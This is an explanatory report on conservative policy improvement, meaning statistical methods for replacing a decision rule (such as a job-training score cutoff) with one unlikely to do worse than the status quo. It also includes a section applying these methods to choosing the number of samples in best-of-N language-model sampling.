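# Conservative policy improvement: choosing a new rule that is unlikely to do worse than the status quo

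## What does it mean for a new rule to be safe?

Conservative policy improvement is a family of methods for replacing a decision rule with a better one, with only a low chance that the new rule does worse. The methods come from statistics, econometrics and decision theory. They suit institutions that already decide by rule, such as a court that sorts arrestees by risk score or a welfare office with an income limit. These institutions want to choose a new rule using records of what happened under the present one, but the records only partly cover what would happen under the new rule.

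Suppose a job-training agency scores every applicant from 0 to 100, serves only those who score 60 or more, and is considering lowering the cutoff to 50. Situations like this are common. For example, *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2022) studies ACCES, a Colombian loan programme for low-income students that uses test-score cutoffs to decide who is eligible.

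### Policies and their value

A policy, or rule, maps what the agency knows about a case to the action it takes. Here x is the score, and the action is 1 for serving and 0 for turning away. The status quo policy, or baseline, is π₀(x) = 1 if x ≥ 60 and 0 otherwise. The proposed policy π lowers the cutoff to 50. The policy class is the set of rules the agency would consider, here perhaps every cutoff from 0 to 100. Administrative convenience shapes this set as much as statistics does. Zhang and colleagues consider only cutoffs in their application because those are what officials can most directly change.

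Comparing two rules means asking what would happen to the same applicant under each action. Statisticians call these the potential outcomes. Y(1) is the applicant's outcome if served, and Y(0) is the outcome if turned away. Let the outcome be 1 if the applicant is in work a year later and 0 otherwise. Every applicant has both potential outcomes, but the agency sees only one. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, and cannot go back and spend the same year on the other. Statisticians instead estimate an average effect across people. Applicants who are served provide information about the mean of Y(1), those turned away provide information about the mean of Y(0), and the difference between the means is the average effect.

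The notation assumes that training one applicant does not change another's prospects. It also assumes that moving the cutoff affects outcomes only by changing who gets served, a condition that Zhang and colleagues state explicitly. The second assumption fails if, for example, people who would have scored 70 stop preparing once they hear that 50 is enough.

The utility u(y, a) puts a number on reaching outcome y by way of action a, so it can include the cost of acting. Suppose a person in work counts for 1 and a training place costs 0.1. The value of a policy is its expected utility, averaged over the population:

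V(π) = E[u(Y(π(X)), π(X))]

The gain over the status quo is V(π) − V(π₀), and a negative gain is harm. The two cutoffs treat everyone alike except applicants who score between 50 and 60, so all the others cancel out of the difference:

V(π) − V(π₀) = Pr(50 ≤ X < 60) × (p₁ − p₀ − 0.1)

Here p₁ is the share of applicants in that band who would be in work if the agency served them, and p₀ is the share who would be in work if it did not. The decision depends entirely on these applicants. The oracle policy is the member of the policy class with the highest value. Only someone who knew the true effects could pick it, but it is a useful benchmark.

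### Sampling error and lack of identification

Suppose a fifth of all applicants fall in the band, and 40 per cent of those on file found work without training. That 40 per cent is an estimate of p₀. Its standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 such applicants on file and about half a point with 10,000. This is sampling error, and more records shrink it towards zero.

The agency cannot estimate p₁ from its records, however many it collects, because it has never trained anyone who scored below 60 and won't while the current rule stands. Based on the data alone, p₁ could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the gain could be anywhere from 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.10 to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.10.

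Econometricians call this second obstacle a lack of identification. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski 2022) traces the term to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed a thought experiment in which we suppose we know the probability distribution of the observations exactly and ask what remains unknown. Sometimes we can still only narrow a quantity to a range of values, though a smaller one than logic alone would allow. The quantity is then partially identified, and the range is its identified set (Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*). The agency's gain is partially identified because its range is narrower than the range of −0.22 to +0.18 that was possible before the agency looked at any data.

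Narrowing an identified set requires a different kind of data or a stronger assumption. The agency could admit a few applicants from the band by lottery, if that is legal and ethical. Or it could assume that training does not reduce employment in the band on average. Then p₁ is at least 0.4, and the bottom of the range rises from −0.10 to −0.02. But stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

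The problem arises because the rule is deterministic. Most methods for learning policies from data require overlap, the condition that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each action: 0 < Pr(A = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x, where A is the action taken. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) notes that when assignment is deterministic, the outcomes of at least one treatment can never be observed. Many standard methods weight each observed outcome by one over the probability of the action that person received, so that if few applicants of some kind were served, those few represent the rest. This weighting can't work when the probability is zero, because there are no observed outcomes to weight.

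Public bodies often choose deterministic rules because they are transparent. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) mentions eligibility for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, and the MELD score for liver transplants. It studies the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing arrestees before trial. A randomised trial of 1,891 cases varied whether the judge saw the scores and recommendations, but a fixed formula produced them throughout, so no arrestee had any chance of receiving a different recommendation. Such a trial compares using a rule with not using it, so it does not test other rules.

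The records can still be used to estimate the effect of training at 60, because applicants who score 59 and 60 are nearly alike. If average outcomes would otherwise vary continuously with the score, the jump at 60 is that effect. How much the analyst can infer from this about someone who scored 52 depends on how quickly they think the effect could change between 52 and 60.

### Three promises

"Safe" can mean quite different things, but in conservative policy improvement it means that the new rule's average value across the population is no lower than the status quo's, V(π) ≥ V(π₀). *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses this definition for sequential decisions, and Ben-Michael and colleagues use it for single ones. The average is based on the policy maker's utility, and Ben-Michael and colleagues are explicit that safety in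 this sense implies nothing for people who would weigh outcomes differently. If p₁ is 0.6, lowering the cutoff gains 0.02 per applicant by the policy maker's utility but loses 0.02 for someone who thinks a training place costs 0.3.

A promise that no individual will be worse off is far stronger than a promise about the average outcome. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients who each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery for everyone at both points produces the highest total outcome, 30, but half the time it leaves a patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery at the first point followed by medication at the second produces a total of 29 and halves that rate.

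Individual harm is also harder to detect than average harm. Suppose the agency knew that p₁ is 0.6 and p₀ is 0.4. Training might help 20 per cent of the band and hurt no one. Or it might find work for the 60 per cent who would otherwise have had none, and prevent the other 40 per cent from getting jobs they would have found. Even an ideal randomised trial could not distinguish these cases, because both give the same two averages and we can observe only one potential outcome for each person. In this example, a rule that is safe on average could harm anywhere from no one to 40 per cent of the band.

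Then there is the promise of small regret, where regret is the shortfall from the oracle policy π⋆, that is V(π⋆) − V(π). Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, describes this shortfall, averaged over samples, as the mainstream criterion in the econometrics of policy choice, and *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) measures policies by the same difference in value. Small regret does give some protection against harm. If the policy class includes the status quo, the oracle is at least as good as the status quo, so

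V(π₀) − V(π) ≤ V(π⋆) − V(π)

and the harm can never exceed the regret. But a procedure that keeps regret below 0.05 may still leave the agency almost 0.05 worse off than when it started, which is no comfort if the old rule was nearly as good as the oracle. In the other direction, an agency that keeps its cutoff at 60 for ever is perfectly safe. If p₁ is in truth 0.9, it also forgoes at least 0.08 per applicant for ever.

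Safety requires less data than optimality. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) shows that finding a policy that improves on a baseline can take strictly fewer observations than finding the best one. When an action makes almost no difference to some group, it takes a very large sample to learn whether the action helps or harms that group. The best policy has to make the right choice for the group, but a policy can improve on the baseline by changing only what it does for other groups.

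Much of the literature measures "regret" against the baseline. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) minimise a candidate policy's worst-case regret relative to a baseline such as the current standard of care. Their outcomes are losses, so lower is better and negative regret means the policy does better than the baseline. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the word the same way. From here on, this report uses "regret" only for the shortfall from the oracle and "gain" for the comparison with the status quo.

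### What the guarantee covers

The agency uses one batch of records to choose its new rule, and a different batch from the same population might have led it to a different rule. A safety guarantee therefore limits the probability, over possible samples and under stated assumptions, that the chosen rule does worse than the status quo by more than a stated margin. In the version that Ben-Michael and colleagues prove, the rule stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − α − δ, where α and δ are small error rates fixed in advance.

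In a simulation, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) draws 500 separate datasets from an artificial population whose true effects are known, runs each method on every dataset, and counts how often the chosen policy's value is lower than the baseline's. A safety guarantee limits that frequency. A real agency has only one dataset, so it can't observe the frequency directly. Opocher notes that guarantees of small regret likewise apply to the method of producing recommendations, not to the recommendation produced from a particular sample.

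By this measure, a procedure that never changes the rule is perfectly safe, so the guarantee means little unless we also know how often the procedure finds an improvement. Bastani and colleagues account for both safety and the ability to find improvements in their definitions. They let a procedure abstain, and call it valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it either abstains or gives a correct answer. They then ask how large a sample the procedure needs before it reliably stops abstaining.

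Neither α nor δ accounts for the possibility that the assumptions are false. The main assumption is that the true function relating actions and case features to outcomes belongs to the outcome model class, the set of such functions the analyst considers possible. If it does not, the guarantee no longer holds, however large the sample. Another assumption is that the people the new rule will govern resemble the people in the records. Opocher notes that applications usually leave this one implicit. It may not hold if, for example, an agency uses records from a boom to choose a cutoff that takes effect in a recession.

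For each rule in the policy class, the agency bounds the gain over the status quo, using the data, an allowance for sampling error and assumptions it is prepared to defend. The lower bound is that rule's worst case, and the agency chooses the rule whose worst case is best. Some authors minimize the worst-case regret instead. The status quo is in the class and its gain over itself is zero, so the agency keeps the current cutoff if no other rule has a worst case above zero.

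With p₁ known only to be at least 0.4, the worst case for a cutoff of 50 is −0.02, so the agency keeps 60. If it could defend a range for p₁ of 0.55 to 0.8, the gain would lie between 0.01 and 0.06, and lowering the cutoff to 50 would be better than keeping it at 60. A rule can also fall back on the old decision for only some applicants. When a rule can treat each kind of applicant separately, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that the rule with the best worst-case gain keeps the old decision wherever the identified range for the effect contains zero, and may change it elsewhere. Moving a cutoff, however, changes decisions for a whole stretch of scores at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that the change must then be judged by the sum of gains and losses over everyone whose treatment would change, so a large enough gain among applicants who score 58 can offset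 a possible loss among those who score 51.

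## How can sampling error be kept from making things worse?

Suppose the job-training agency has run a lottery that gave applicants at every score some chance of a training place. The agency can now identify the value of every cutoff from its records, so sampling error is the only remaining obstacle. For each cutoff, it has an estimated gain over the status quo and a standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true gain.

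Adopting the rule with the highest estimate, which econometricians call empirical welfare maximisation, tends to pick rules that were lucky in the sample. If the agency tests 20 rules with no true gain, using independent estimates and a one-sided 5 per cent level for each, the probability that at least one shows a significant gain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64 per cent. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates exceeds the true gain by almost 1.9 standard errors. These numbers barely change if the rules are very slightly harmful instead of useless, so the agency would still find "significant" evidence for a harmful rule more often than not.

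Rules in a real policy class usually overlap. Cutoffs of 50 and 51 treat almost everyone alike, so their estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. Picking the best-looking of 20 neighbouring cutoffs therefore carries less risk of choosing a rule that looks good only by chance than picking from 20 unrelated rules, though some risk remains.

### Choosing by the lower bound

Suppose rule A has an estimated gain of 5 with a standard error of 4, and rule B has an estimated gain of 4 with a standard error of 1. Rule A has the higher estimate, but a cautious agency instead compares lower confidence bounds, subtracting a multiple of the standard error from each estimate. With one rule, a multiple of 1.645 puts the bound below the true gain in 95 per cent of samples. With two rules, the agency wants both bounds to hold at once, so it allows each an error rate of 2.5 per cent and uses 1.96.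 The bound is 5 − 1.96 × 4 ≈ −2.8 for A and 4 − 1.96 × 1 ≈ 2.0 for B, so the agency adopts B. If both bounds had been negative, it would have kept the status quo.

The data do not show that B is better than A. The two estimates differ by 1, and if they are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 4.1. The agency prefers B because the data are harder to reconcile with a loss under B than with a loss under A.

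The price of comparing more rules rises slowly. Dividing the 5 per cent among 20 rules gives a multiple of 2.8, and dividing it among 1,000 gives 3.9. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, replace this division with a sharper calculation. The lower bound for a policy π is

L(π) = V̂(π) − q × ŝ(π)

where V̂ is the estimated value and ŝ its standard error. To find q, they simulate many sets of estimation errors with the same correlations as the real estimates, record the largest standardised error in each set, and take the 95th percentile of those maxima. When rules overlap heavily, q is smaller than the multiple that simple division would give. All the bounds then hold together with probability of about 95 per cent, so the bound for whichever policy the agency picks holds too. The agency adopts the policy with the highest bound and reports that bound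 as a level the policy should reach.

The guarantee is exact if the estimates are normally distributed with known standard errors, and approximate otherwise. Regret is also bounded, and the bound depends on how precisely the data measure the oracle policy's value. For choosing the policy with the highest estimate, the bound depends instead on the least precisely measured policy in the class. Caution about noise can therefore reduce regret if the best policies are among the well-measured ones.

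Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the lower-bound method to 14 American social programmes, using estimates of the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government spending. Among programmes for people over 25, a wrap-around support programme has the highest estimate, 1.39, but its standard error is 1.11. If the whole budget went there, the lower bound on the return would be −2.14. The method instead puts 97 per cent of the budget into Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for single adults, where the estimate is 1.16 and the standard error 0.04. This lowers the estimated return from 1.39 to 1.17 but raises the lower bound from −2.14 to 1.04.

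For younger people, no programme is both promising and precisely measured, so the method splits the budget almost equally between Head Start (an early-education programme) and a grant for low-income students in Wisconsin. Because the two estimates come from separate studies, their errors partly cancel, and the lower bound is 0.76, compared with 0.48 for Head Start alone. These bounds account only for statistical error, not for the modelling choices in the original studies, which change the estimate considerably for some programmes.

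### A bound on value is not a bound on gain

A high lower bound on a policy's value does not by itself show that the policy beats the status quo, because the status quo's value is uncertain too. One of the trials that Chernozhukov and colleagues reanalyse offered members of Kenyan savings groups various devices for putting money aside for health. The lower-bound method finds a policy that assigns devices by sex and marital status, with a lower bound of 366 shillings on spending on preventive health products. The estimate for the control group, which received no device, is 299 shillings, with a lower bound of 137. That bound is 162 below the estimate, and an equal margin above the estimate would reach 461. Comparing 366 with 299 would therefore overstate how sure we can be that the policy does better.

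In simulations based on three trials, Chernozhukov and colleagues treat the trial estimates as the truth, draw 10,000 sets of noisy estimates around them, and record each method's regret as a percentage of the best attainable value.

| Outcome | Highest estimate: mean (95th percentile) | Best lower bound: mean (95th percentile) | Always keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccinations, India | 8.0 (32.1) | 8.9 (12.8) | 34.1 |
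| Vaccinations per dollar, India | 1.7 (4.9) | 1.0 (3.8) | 6.6 |
| Health spending, Kenya | 15.9 (33.9) | 28.1 (41.5) | 66.4 |
| Days worked by rickshaw drivers, India | 1.4 (4.5) | 0.8 (2.2) | 1.4 |

For measles vaccinations, the lower-bound method has slightly higher average regret but avoids high regret in unlucky samples. In Kenya it does worse on both measures, because the best policy there also has the least precise estimate.

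The table also bounds how often each method picks something worse than the control. In the first three rows, even the 95th percentile of regret lies below the control's regret, so both methods make that mistake in at most 5 per cent of draws. In the trial that paid rickshaw drivers to stay sober, the control forgoes only 1.4 per cent of the best attainable value, but regret under the lower-bound method reaches 2.2 per cent or more in at least one draw in 20. In each of those draws, the method adopts a rule that is worse than the control. This does not violate the method's guarantee, which does not include beating the control.

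To get a safety guarantee, the agency has to define value as the gain over the status quo before it computes the bounds. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the formulas for doing so.

### How many answers should a language model sample?

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, build their method on the gain over the status quo from the start. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a language model, scores them with a second model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The status quo is N = 1. A larger N always raises the score, but the score is only a stand-in for quality. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy can peak and then fall as N grows, because the search increasingly finds wrong answers with high scores.

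The records hold one answer per problem, marked right or wrong. To estimate accuracy at another N, the method weights each recorded answer by how much more often best-of-N would return it than a single draw would. If a fraction F of the model's answers to that problem score lower, and there are no ties, the weight is N × F^(N−1). At N = 2, weights range from 0 for an answer at the very bottom to 2 for one at the very top. At N = 256, almost all the weight falls on a few answers near the top, so 3,973 problems carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones.

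The selection rule works like the choice between A and B. For each candidate N, it estimates the gain over N = 1 and subtracts a multiple of the standard error to get a lower bound. The multiple is again large enough for all the bounds to hold at once. The rule picks the N with the highest lower bound if that bound is positive, and N = 1 otherwise. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the chosen N does no worse than N = 1 with probability at least 1 − α, up to an error that vanishes as the number of records grows.

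They test the rule with two estimators. One uses only the weights. The other, called doubly robust, starts from a model's prediction of whether each answer is right and uses the weights only to correct that prediction. The results below are for one language model, Qwen3.5-4B, over 100 repetitions. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy, and harm is the share of repetitions in which the chosen N was worse than N = 1.

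| Scorer | Estimator | Highest estimate: gain (harm) | Best lower bound: gain (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Weights alone | −0.84 (77%) | 0.00 (1%) |
| OpenAssistant | Doubly robust | −0.82 (73%) | −0.19 (14%) |
| Skywork | Weights alone | +2.57 (0%) | +0.38 (0%) |
| Skywork | Doubly robust | +2.91 (0%) | +2.23 (0%) |

With the OpenAssistant scorer, N = 1 is the best choice on the list, so any change does harm. Picking the highest estimate leads to a harmful change in about three-quarters of runs, and using the lower bound reduces this to 14 per cent. The remaining errors come from a weakness in the approximation. At N = 256, the doubly robust estimator's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in only 85 per cent of runs, so its lower bounds were too high. Adding N = 512 to the list raised the harm rate to 33 per cent. Weighting alone gives much wider intervals, and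 its harm rate stayed at 1 per cent.

The Skywork scorer ranks answers well, and sampling more of them helps, so wide intervals lead to missed improvement. Weighting alone gains only 0.38 of the 3.11 points available, while the doubly robust version gains 2.23.

### Learning on one part of the data, testing on another

An older design splits the records so that no correction for many comparisons is needed. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced it in 2015 as high-confidence policy improvement. The agency searches one part of its data for a promising rule, by any method. It then estimates that rule's gain on the other part, adopts the rule if the lower bound is above zero, and otherwise keeps the status quo. Since the test data played no part in the search, a rule that looked good there by luck has no advantage in the test. With the 20 useless rules, the chance that one passes falls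 from 64 per cent back to 5 per cent.

Splitting the records leaves a smaller sample for each task. If the agency splits them equally, the standard error in the test grows by a factor of √2, so the bound lies 1.645 × √2 ≈ 2.33 full-sample standard errors below the estimate. The agency would use the same multiple if it tested five rules on all the data and divided the 5 per cent equally among them. With two rules like A and B, it does better to use all the data and correct for the number of rules. With hundreds of unrelated rules, splitting gives a tighter bound, although the search may choose a worse candidate because it also uses only half the data.

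*Policy Learning with Abstention* describes two versions of the 2015 method. One uses intervals that are valid at any sample size, and the other uses a t-test, which relies on the estimate being roughly normal. The paper then improves on the kind of candidate that goes into the test. A rule with the highest estimate takes a position on everyone, including people for whom the data say almost nothing. Those guesses add noise to the test without adding much expected gain. The proposed method leaves such cases to the status quo:

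1. On half of the learning data, find the rule with the highest estimate and all the rules that come close to it.
2. For each close rival, build a version of the top rule that decides only where the two agree and abstains elsewhere.
3. On the other half of the learning data, pick the best of these versions. Each abstention counts as a coin toss between the two actions plus a small bonus.
4. Wherever the chosen version abstains, fill in the decision of the status quo.
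5. On the test data, compute a lower bound for the gain of the completed rule, and adopt the rule if the bound is positive.

Suppose a cutoff of 50 has the highest estimate and a cutoff of 55 comes close. The two rules differ only on applicants who score between 50 and 55. The status quo, with its cutoff of 60, rejects those applicants, so the completed rule rejects them too and has a cutoff of 55. It still accepts applicants who score between 55 and 60, a change from the status quo that both rules make.

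A larger bonus means more abstention and a rule closer to the status quo. The experiments try five bonuses from 0 to 0.20 in rising order and adopt the first rule that passes. Each test uses an error rate of 1 per cent, so the combined error rate for all five is at most 5 per cent.

With a positive bonus, the theoretical limit on the method's regret against the best rule in the class shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, instead of the usual 1/√n. A hundred times more data thus cuts the limit by a factor of about 100 instead of 10. But this calculation counts the bonus as a real gain. In the cases that earn the bonus, an agency actually gets only the status quo's results, which may be worse than those of a coin toss. The method's protection against harm comes entirely from the final test.

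In simulations with 200 to 5,000 records, the method adopted a harmful rule in at most 5 per cent of runs. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often and had a larger average gain than either version of the 2015 method or a plain search for the highest estimate followed by the same test. With 500 or fewer, the plain search did better, probably because the new method splits its data three ways. The simulated treatment effect was a simple function of two features, and each person had at least a 10 per cent chance of either action, so records with less overlap could well require a larger sample before abstention helps.

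### Limiting the distance from a safe policy

The designs so far decide whether to adopt a candidate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, ask instead how far to move towards it. They start with a safe policy π₀, which chooses actions at random with known probabilities and whose rate of rule-breaking is known to be acceptable. They also have a new policy π₁ that someone has optimised for performance. For each case x and action a, they form a compromise

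π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π₁(a | x), β × π₀(a | x))

and rescale it so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the safe policy offers an applicant training with probability 0.1 and the new policy with probability 0.8. At β = 0.5 the compromise offers it with probability 0.2, at β = 2 with probability 0.5, and at β = 8 with the full 0.8.

To choose β, the method starts near the safe policy and gradually moves away from it. At each step it reweights the safe policy's records to estimate how often the compromise would break the rule, and adds an allowance for the next, unseen case being the worst possible. It stops before this figure exceeds the user's tolerance α. If it instead estimated every compromise separately and took the boldest one that looked safe, the problem of the 20 rules would return, because it would tend to pick compromises whose risk the data happen to understate.

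The guarantee is that the expected loss from violations is at most α plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one record were replaced. This is weaker than the guarantees above in that it holds only on average over possible sets of records, so some sets may lead to a policy that exceeds the tolerance. It also concerns violations, not value. An agency could count unemployment a year later as the violation and set α to the unemployment rate under the status quo. But the allowance for the unseen case would then often push the figure over the limit at the first step, and the agency would keep the status quo.

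A deterministic status quo causes a more basic problem. If the old rule never assigns training to anyone who scores 52, then β × π₀ is zero for that action at every β, so the compromise never assigns them training either.

In one experiment, a small language model proposes sequences in a test problem that imitates protein design, where many sequences are infeasible. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals soon become infeasible. With control, the infeasible share follows the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60 per cent lead to slightly better sequences than no control, apparently because the model wastes fewer attempts, but few public bodies could accept such a high violation rate. In a second experiment, an algorithm chooses which records to learn from under a tolerance of 20 per cent, and it stays within that limit on three datasets while its prediction error falls. For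 medical question answering, Prinster and colleagues use a related method that filters out doubtful claims instead of adjusting a policy. It keeps the share of false claims within the target and retains at least as many true claims as the alternatives they tried.

### How much data an improvement takes

All these methods can end with no change, so an agency will want to know how many records it needs before a change becomes likely. Bastani and colleagues calculate this for a simple case with k types of people, two actions, normally distributed outcomes and n observations of each type under each action. Their algorithm for finding the best policy returns one only when the estimated effect for every type is clearly positive or clearly negative. Their algorithm for finding an improvement needs only one type that the treatment clearly helps and one that it clearly harms. A policy that treats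 the first type, doesn't treat the second and changes nothing for the other types then beats both treating everyone and treating no one.

In both cases a sufficient number of observations is

n = 8σ² log(2k/δ) / τ²

where δ is the permitted error rate and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between one treated and one untreated outcome. What differs is τ. For the best policy, τ is the smallest effect among all the types. For an improvement, it only has to be an effect size that one helped type and one harmed type both reach. Take ten types, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, and suppose that the treatment helps one type by 0.2, harms another by 0.2, and helps a third by only 0.02. About 1,200 observations per type and action are enough to find an improvement, while the formula for the best policy gives about 120,000. If one type has an effect of exactly zero, no amount of data is enough for the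 best policy.

This compares the new rule with treating everyone or no one. An agency that already uses a more refined rule needs to find at least one type for which the evidence clearly contradicts its current decision. The better its current rule, the harder it is to find such a type.

Sometimes the data can show that a better policy exists without showing which one it is. Bastani and colleagues construct a case with very many types in which one observation per type and action is enough to establish that some improvement exists, because the test adds up weak evidence across all the types. Finding an improvement in the same case takes more observations as the number of types grows, at least for algorithms that treat the types with the strongest evidence first. They have not ruled out that some less natural algorithm would do better.

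Ponomarev and Semenova (2024), in *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning*, also ask how much there is to gain before choosing a rule. They look for a lower bound on the value of the best policy. Since the best policy is at least as good as any other, a lower bound for another policy is also valid for the best one, and they show that a slightly worse policy can give a tighter bound. In their example, treating everyone is a little worse than the best policy, but its value can be measured far more precisely because outcomes without treatment vary ten times as much as outcomes with it. A slightly worse policy can give the tighter bound when many people have treatment effects close to zero. Ponomarev and Semenova found that pattern in a large American trial of job training, where the effect was statistically insignificant at most levels of education.

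A firm could use such a bound to decide whether to build a training centre, and an agency could use it to decide whether to fund a larger trial. Neither could use it to justify a particular rule, because the bound is generally not valid for the value of a rule chosen using the same data.

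## How can a rule be judged if the data never show it in use?

Few agencies can run a lottery at every score. An agency that has records only from its current rule can still use them to calculate part of a new rule's value, and it can use assumptions to put bounds on the rest.

In a smaller version of the job-training example, scores run from 1 to 5, with 20 per cent of applicants at each score, and the agency serves those who score 4 or 5. A year later, 70 per cent of the applicants who scored 4 are in work, compared with 72 per cent of those who scored 5 and 40 per cent of those who scored 3, whom the agency turned away. A training place costs 0.10, as before, and there are enough records to make sampling error negligible. Should the agency also serve applicants who score 3?

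### Splitting a rule's value in two

A new rule usually makes the same decision as the old one for most people. For them, the recorded outcome Y is also the outcome under the new rule. For everyone else, the agency needs m(a, x), the average outcome that people with features x would have under action a. Replacing each unseen outcome with this average leaves the expected value unchanged, so Ben-Michael and colleagues write the value of a rule π as

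V(π, m) = E[ Σₐ π(X, a) { u(a) [ π₀(X, a) Y + (1 − π₀(X, a)) m(a, X) ] + c(a) } ]

Here π(X, a) is 1 if the new rule takes action a for someone with features X, and 0 otherwise, and π₀(X, a) is defined the same way for the status quo. The utility of a good outcome, u(a), is 1 for the agency. The utility of the action itself, c(a), is −0.10 for a training place and 0 for turning someone away. If both rules take action a, π₀(X, a) is 1 and the formula uses the recorded outcome. If only the new rule takes action a, π₀(X, a) is 0 and the formula uses m(a, X), which the agency has never observed.

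The status quo has no unobserved part, so the agency knows its value. In the comparison between the two rules, only applicants who score 3 remain:

V(π) − V(π₀) = 0.2 × [ (m(1, 3) − 0.10) − 0.40 ] = 0.2 × [ m(1, 3) − 0.50 ]

The decision depends only on the unknown success rate that applicants with a score of 3 would have if the agency served them. If that rate is above 0.50, the change is an improvement. The gains below are per person affected, and multiplying them by 0.2 gives the average gain over all applicants.

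The old rule may also have chosen actions at random for some kinds of case but not for others. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, make the same split for such rules. They weight the recorded outcomes to estimate the part where the old rule sometimes took the new action, and they put bounds on the part where it never did.

Fitting a curve to the observed success rates and extending it to score 3 is risky, because many curves fit the records equally well and the analyst cannot tell from the records which one will extend correctly. The *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”* reports a simulation of this approach. The score has ten levels, and the old rule serves the top five. The analyst fits one curve to the served half and another to the unserved half, extends each curve to the other half, and picks the cutoff that then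 looks best. On average, the chosen rule does much worse than the status quo. The test is harsh because the curves are fourth-degree polynomials, which can swing wildly outside the range of the data, and a better-chosen curve might have done well.

### Keeping every function that fits

Instead of picking one curve, the analyst can keep all of them. The restricted model class M contains every function in the outcome model class F that also matches the records:

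M = { f in F : f(π₀(x), x) = m̃(x) for every x }

where m̃(x) is the average recorded outcome of people with features x. In the example, every function in M has a success rate of 0.70 for serving score 4, 0.72 for serving score 5 and 0.40 for not serving score 3. They can differ in the rate for serving score 3, as far as F allows. Each function in M implies a value for the new rule, and the range of these values is the rule's identified set.

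The weakest useful assumption is that outcomes lie between known limits. A success rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the gain from serving score 3 lies between −0.50 and 0.50. These are called Manski's bounds. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) notes that Manski and James Robins derived them independently around 1990. The bounds hold even if there is no overlap and hidden factors shaped past decisions.

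Such bounds are too wide to justify serving a new group, because they always allow that nobody in the group would succeed. They can occasionally justify ending a service. For example, if a training place cost 0.80, the agency would gain by no longer training applicants with a score of 5, even if none of them found work without it.

### Limiting how fast outcomes change

Applicants who score 3 are probably not very different from those who score 4. A Lipschitz restriction makes this precise by limiting how much the average outcome under a given action can change per point of score:

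|m(a, x) − m(a, x′)| ≤ λ |x − x′|

Each score x′ at which the agency has used action a then limits the outcome at every other score x. The lower bound at x is the highest value of m̃(x′) − λ|x − x′| over all such x′, and the upper bound is the lowest value of m̃(x′) + λ|x − x′|.

Suppose the success rate changes by at most 0.05 per point of score. Since the rate is 0.70 at score 4, the rate for serving score 3 must be between 0.65 and 0.75. The rate of 0.72 at score 5 only limits it to between 0.62 and 0.82, which doesn't narrow the range. The gain from serving score 3 is therefore between 0.15 and 0.25, so serving it is an improvement under every function that fits the data and the assumed limit. If the success rate can change by up to 0.25 per point, the gain is between −0.05 and 0.45, so a loss is possible. The smallest possible gain is zero when the limit is 0.20 per point.

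The range widens with distance from the observed cases. If the success rate can change by at most 0.05 per point, the rate for serving score 2 could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. The limits at score 3 do not narrow this range, because they come from the same records. Khan and colleagues prove that this holds generally for Lipschitz restrictions, so the analyst can calculate each range directly from the observed cases. They also prove that the same assumption allows no tighter bounds.

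Ben-Michael and colleagues use an invented example with a single score to show how far such a restriction can move a cutoff. The old rule serves everyone who scores 10 or more, although service would help people at every score. With the true limits, about 0.009 per point, the worst case for serving people who score from 4 up to 10 is better than the observed outcome without service. The cautious rule therefore lowers the cutoff from 10 to 4. Below 4, the range of possible outcomes with service includes the observed outcome without it, so the rule leaves the old decision in place.

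The same kind of restriction can apply to places instead of people. Yata (2021), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, studies a programme in Burkina Faso that scored 293 villages and built schools in the highest-ranking ones. Yata considers whether to build schools in the top 20 per cent of the villages that missed out, using a Lipschitz limit on enrolment to bound what those schools would achieve.

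#### Assumptions about direction and shape

Other restrictions limit the direction of change rather than its speed, and not all of them help a cautious agency. Suppose success among trained applicants never falls as the score rises. Then the success rate for trained applicants with score 3 is at most 0.70, which lowers the best case but leaves the worst case at −0.50. The earlier assumption that training does not reduce success on average is more useful to such an agency because it raises the worst case to −0.10.

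| Assumption about serving score 3 | Success rate if served | Gain per person affected |
|---|---|---|
| None, except that rates lie between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.50 to 0.50 |
| Success does not fall as the score rises | 0 to 0.70 | −0.50 to 0.20 |
| Training does not reduce success | 0.40 to 1 | −0.10 to 0.50 |
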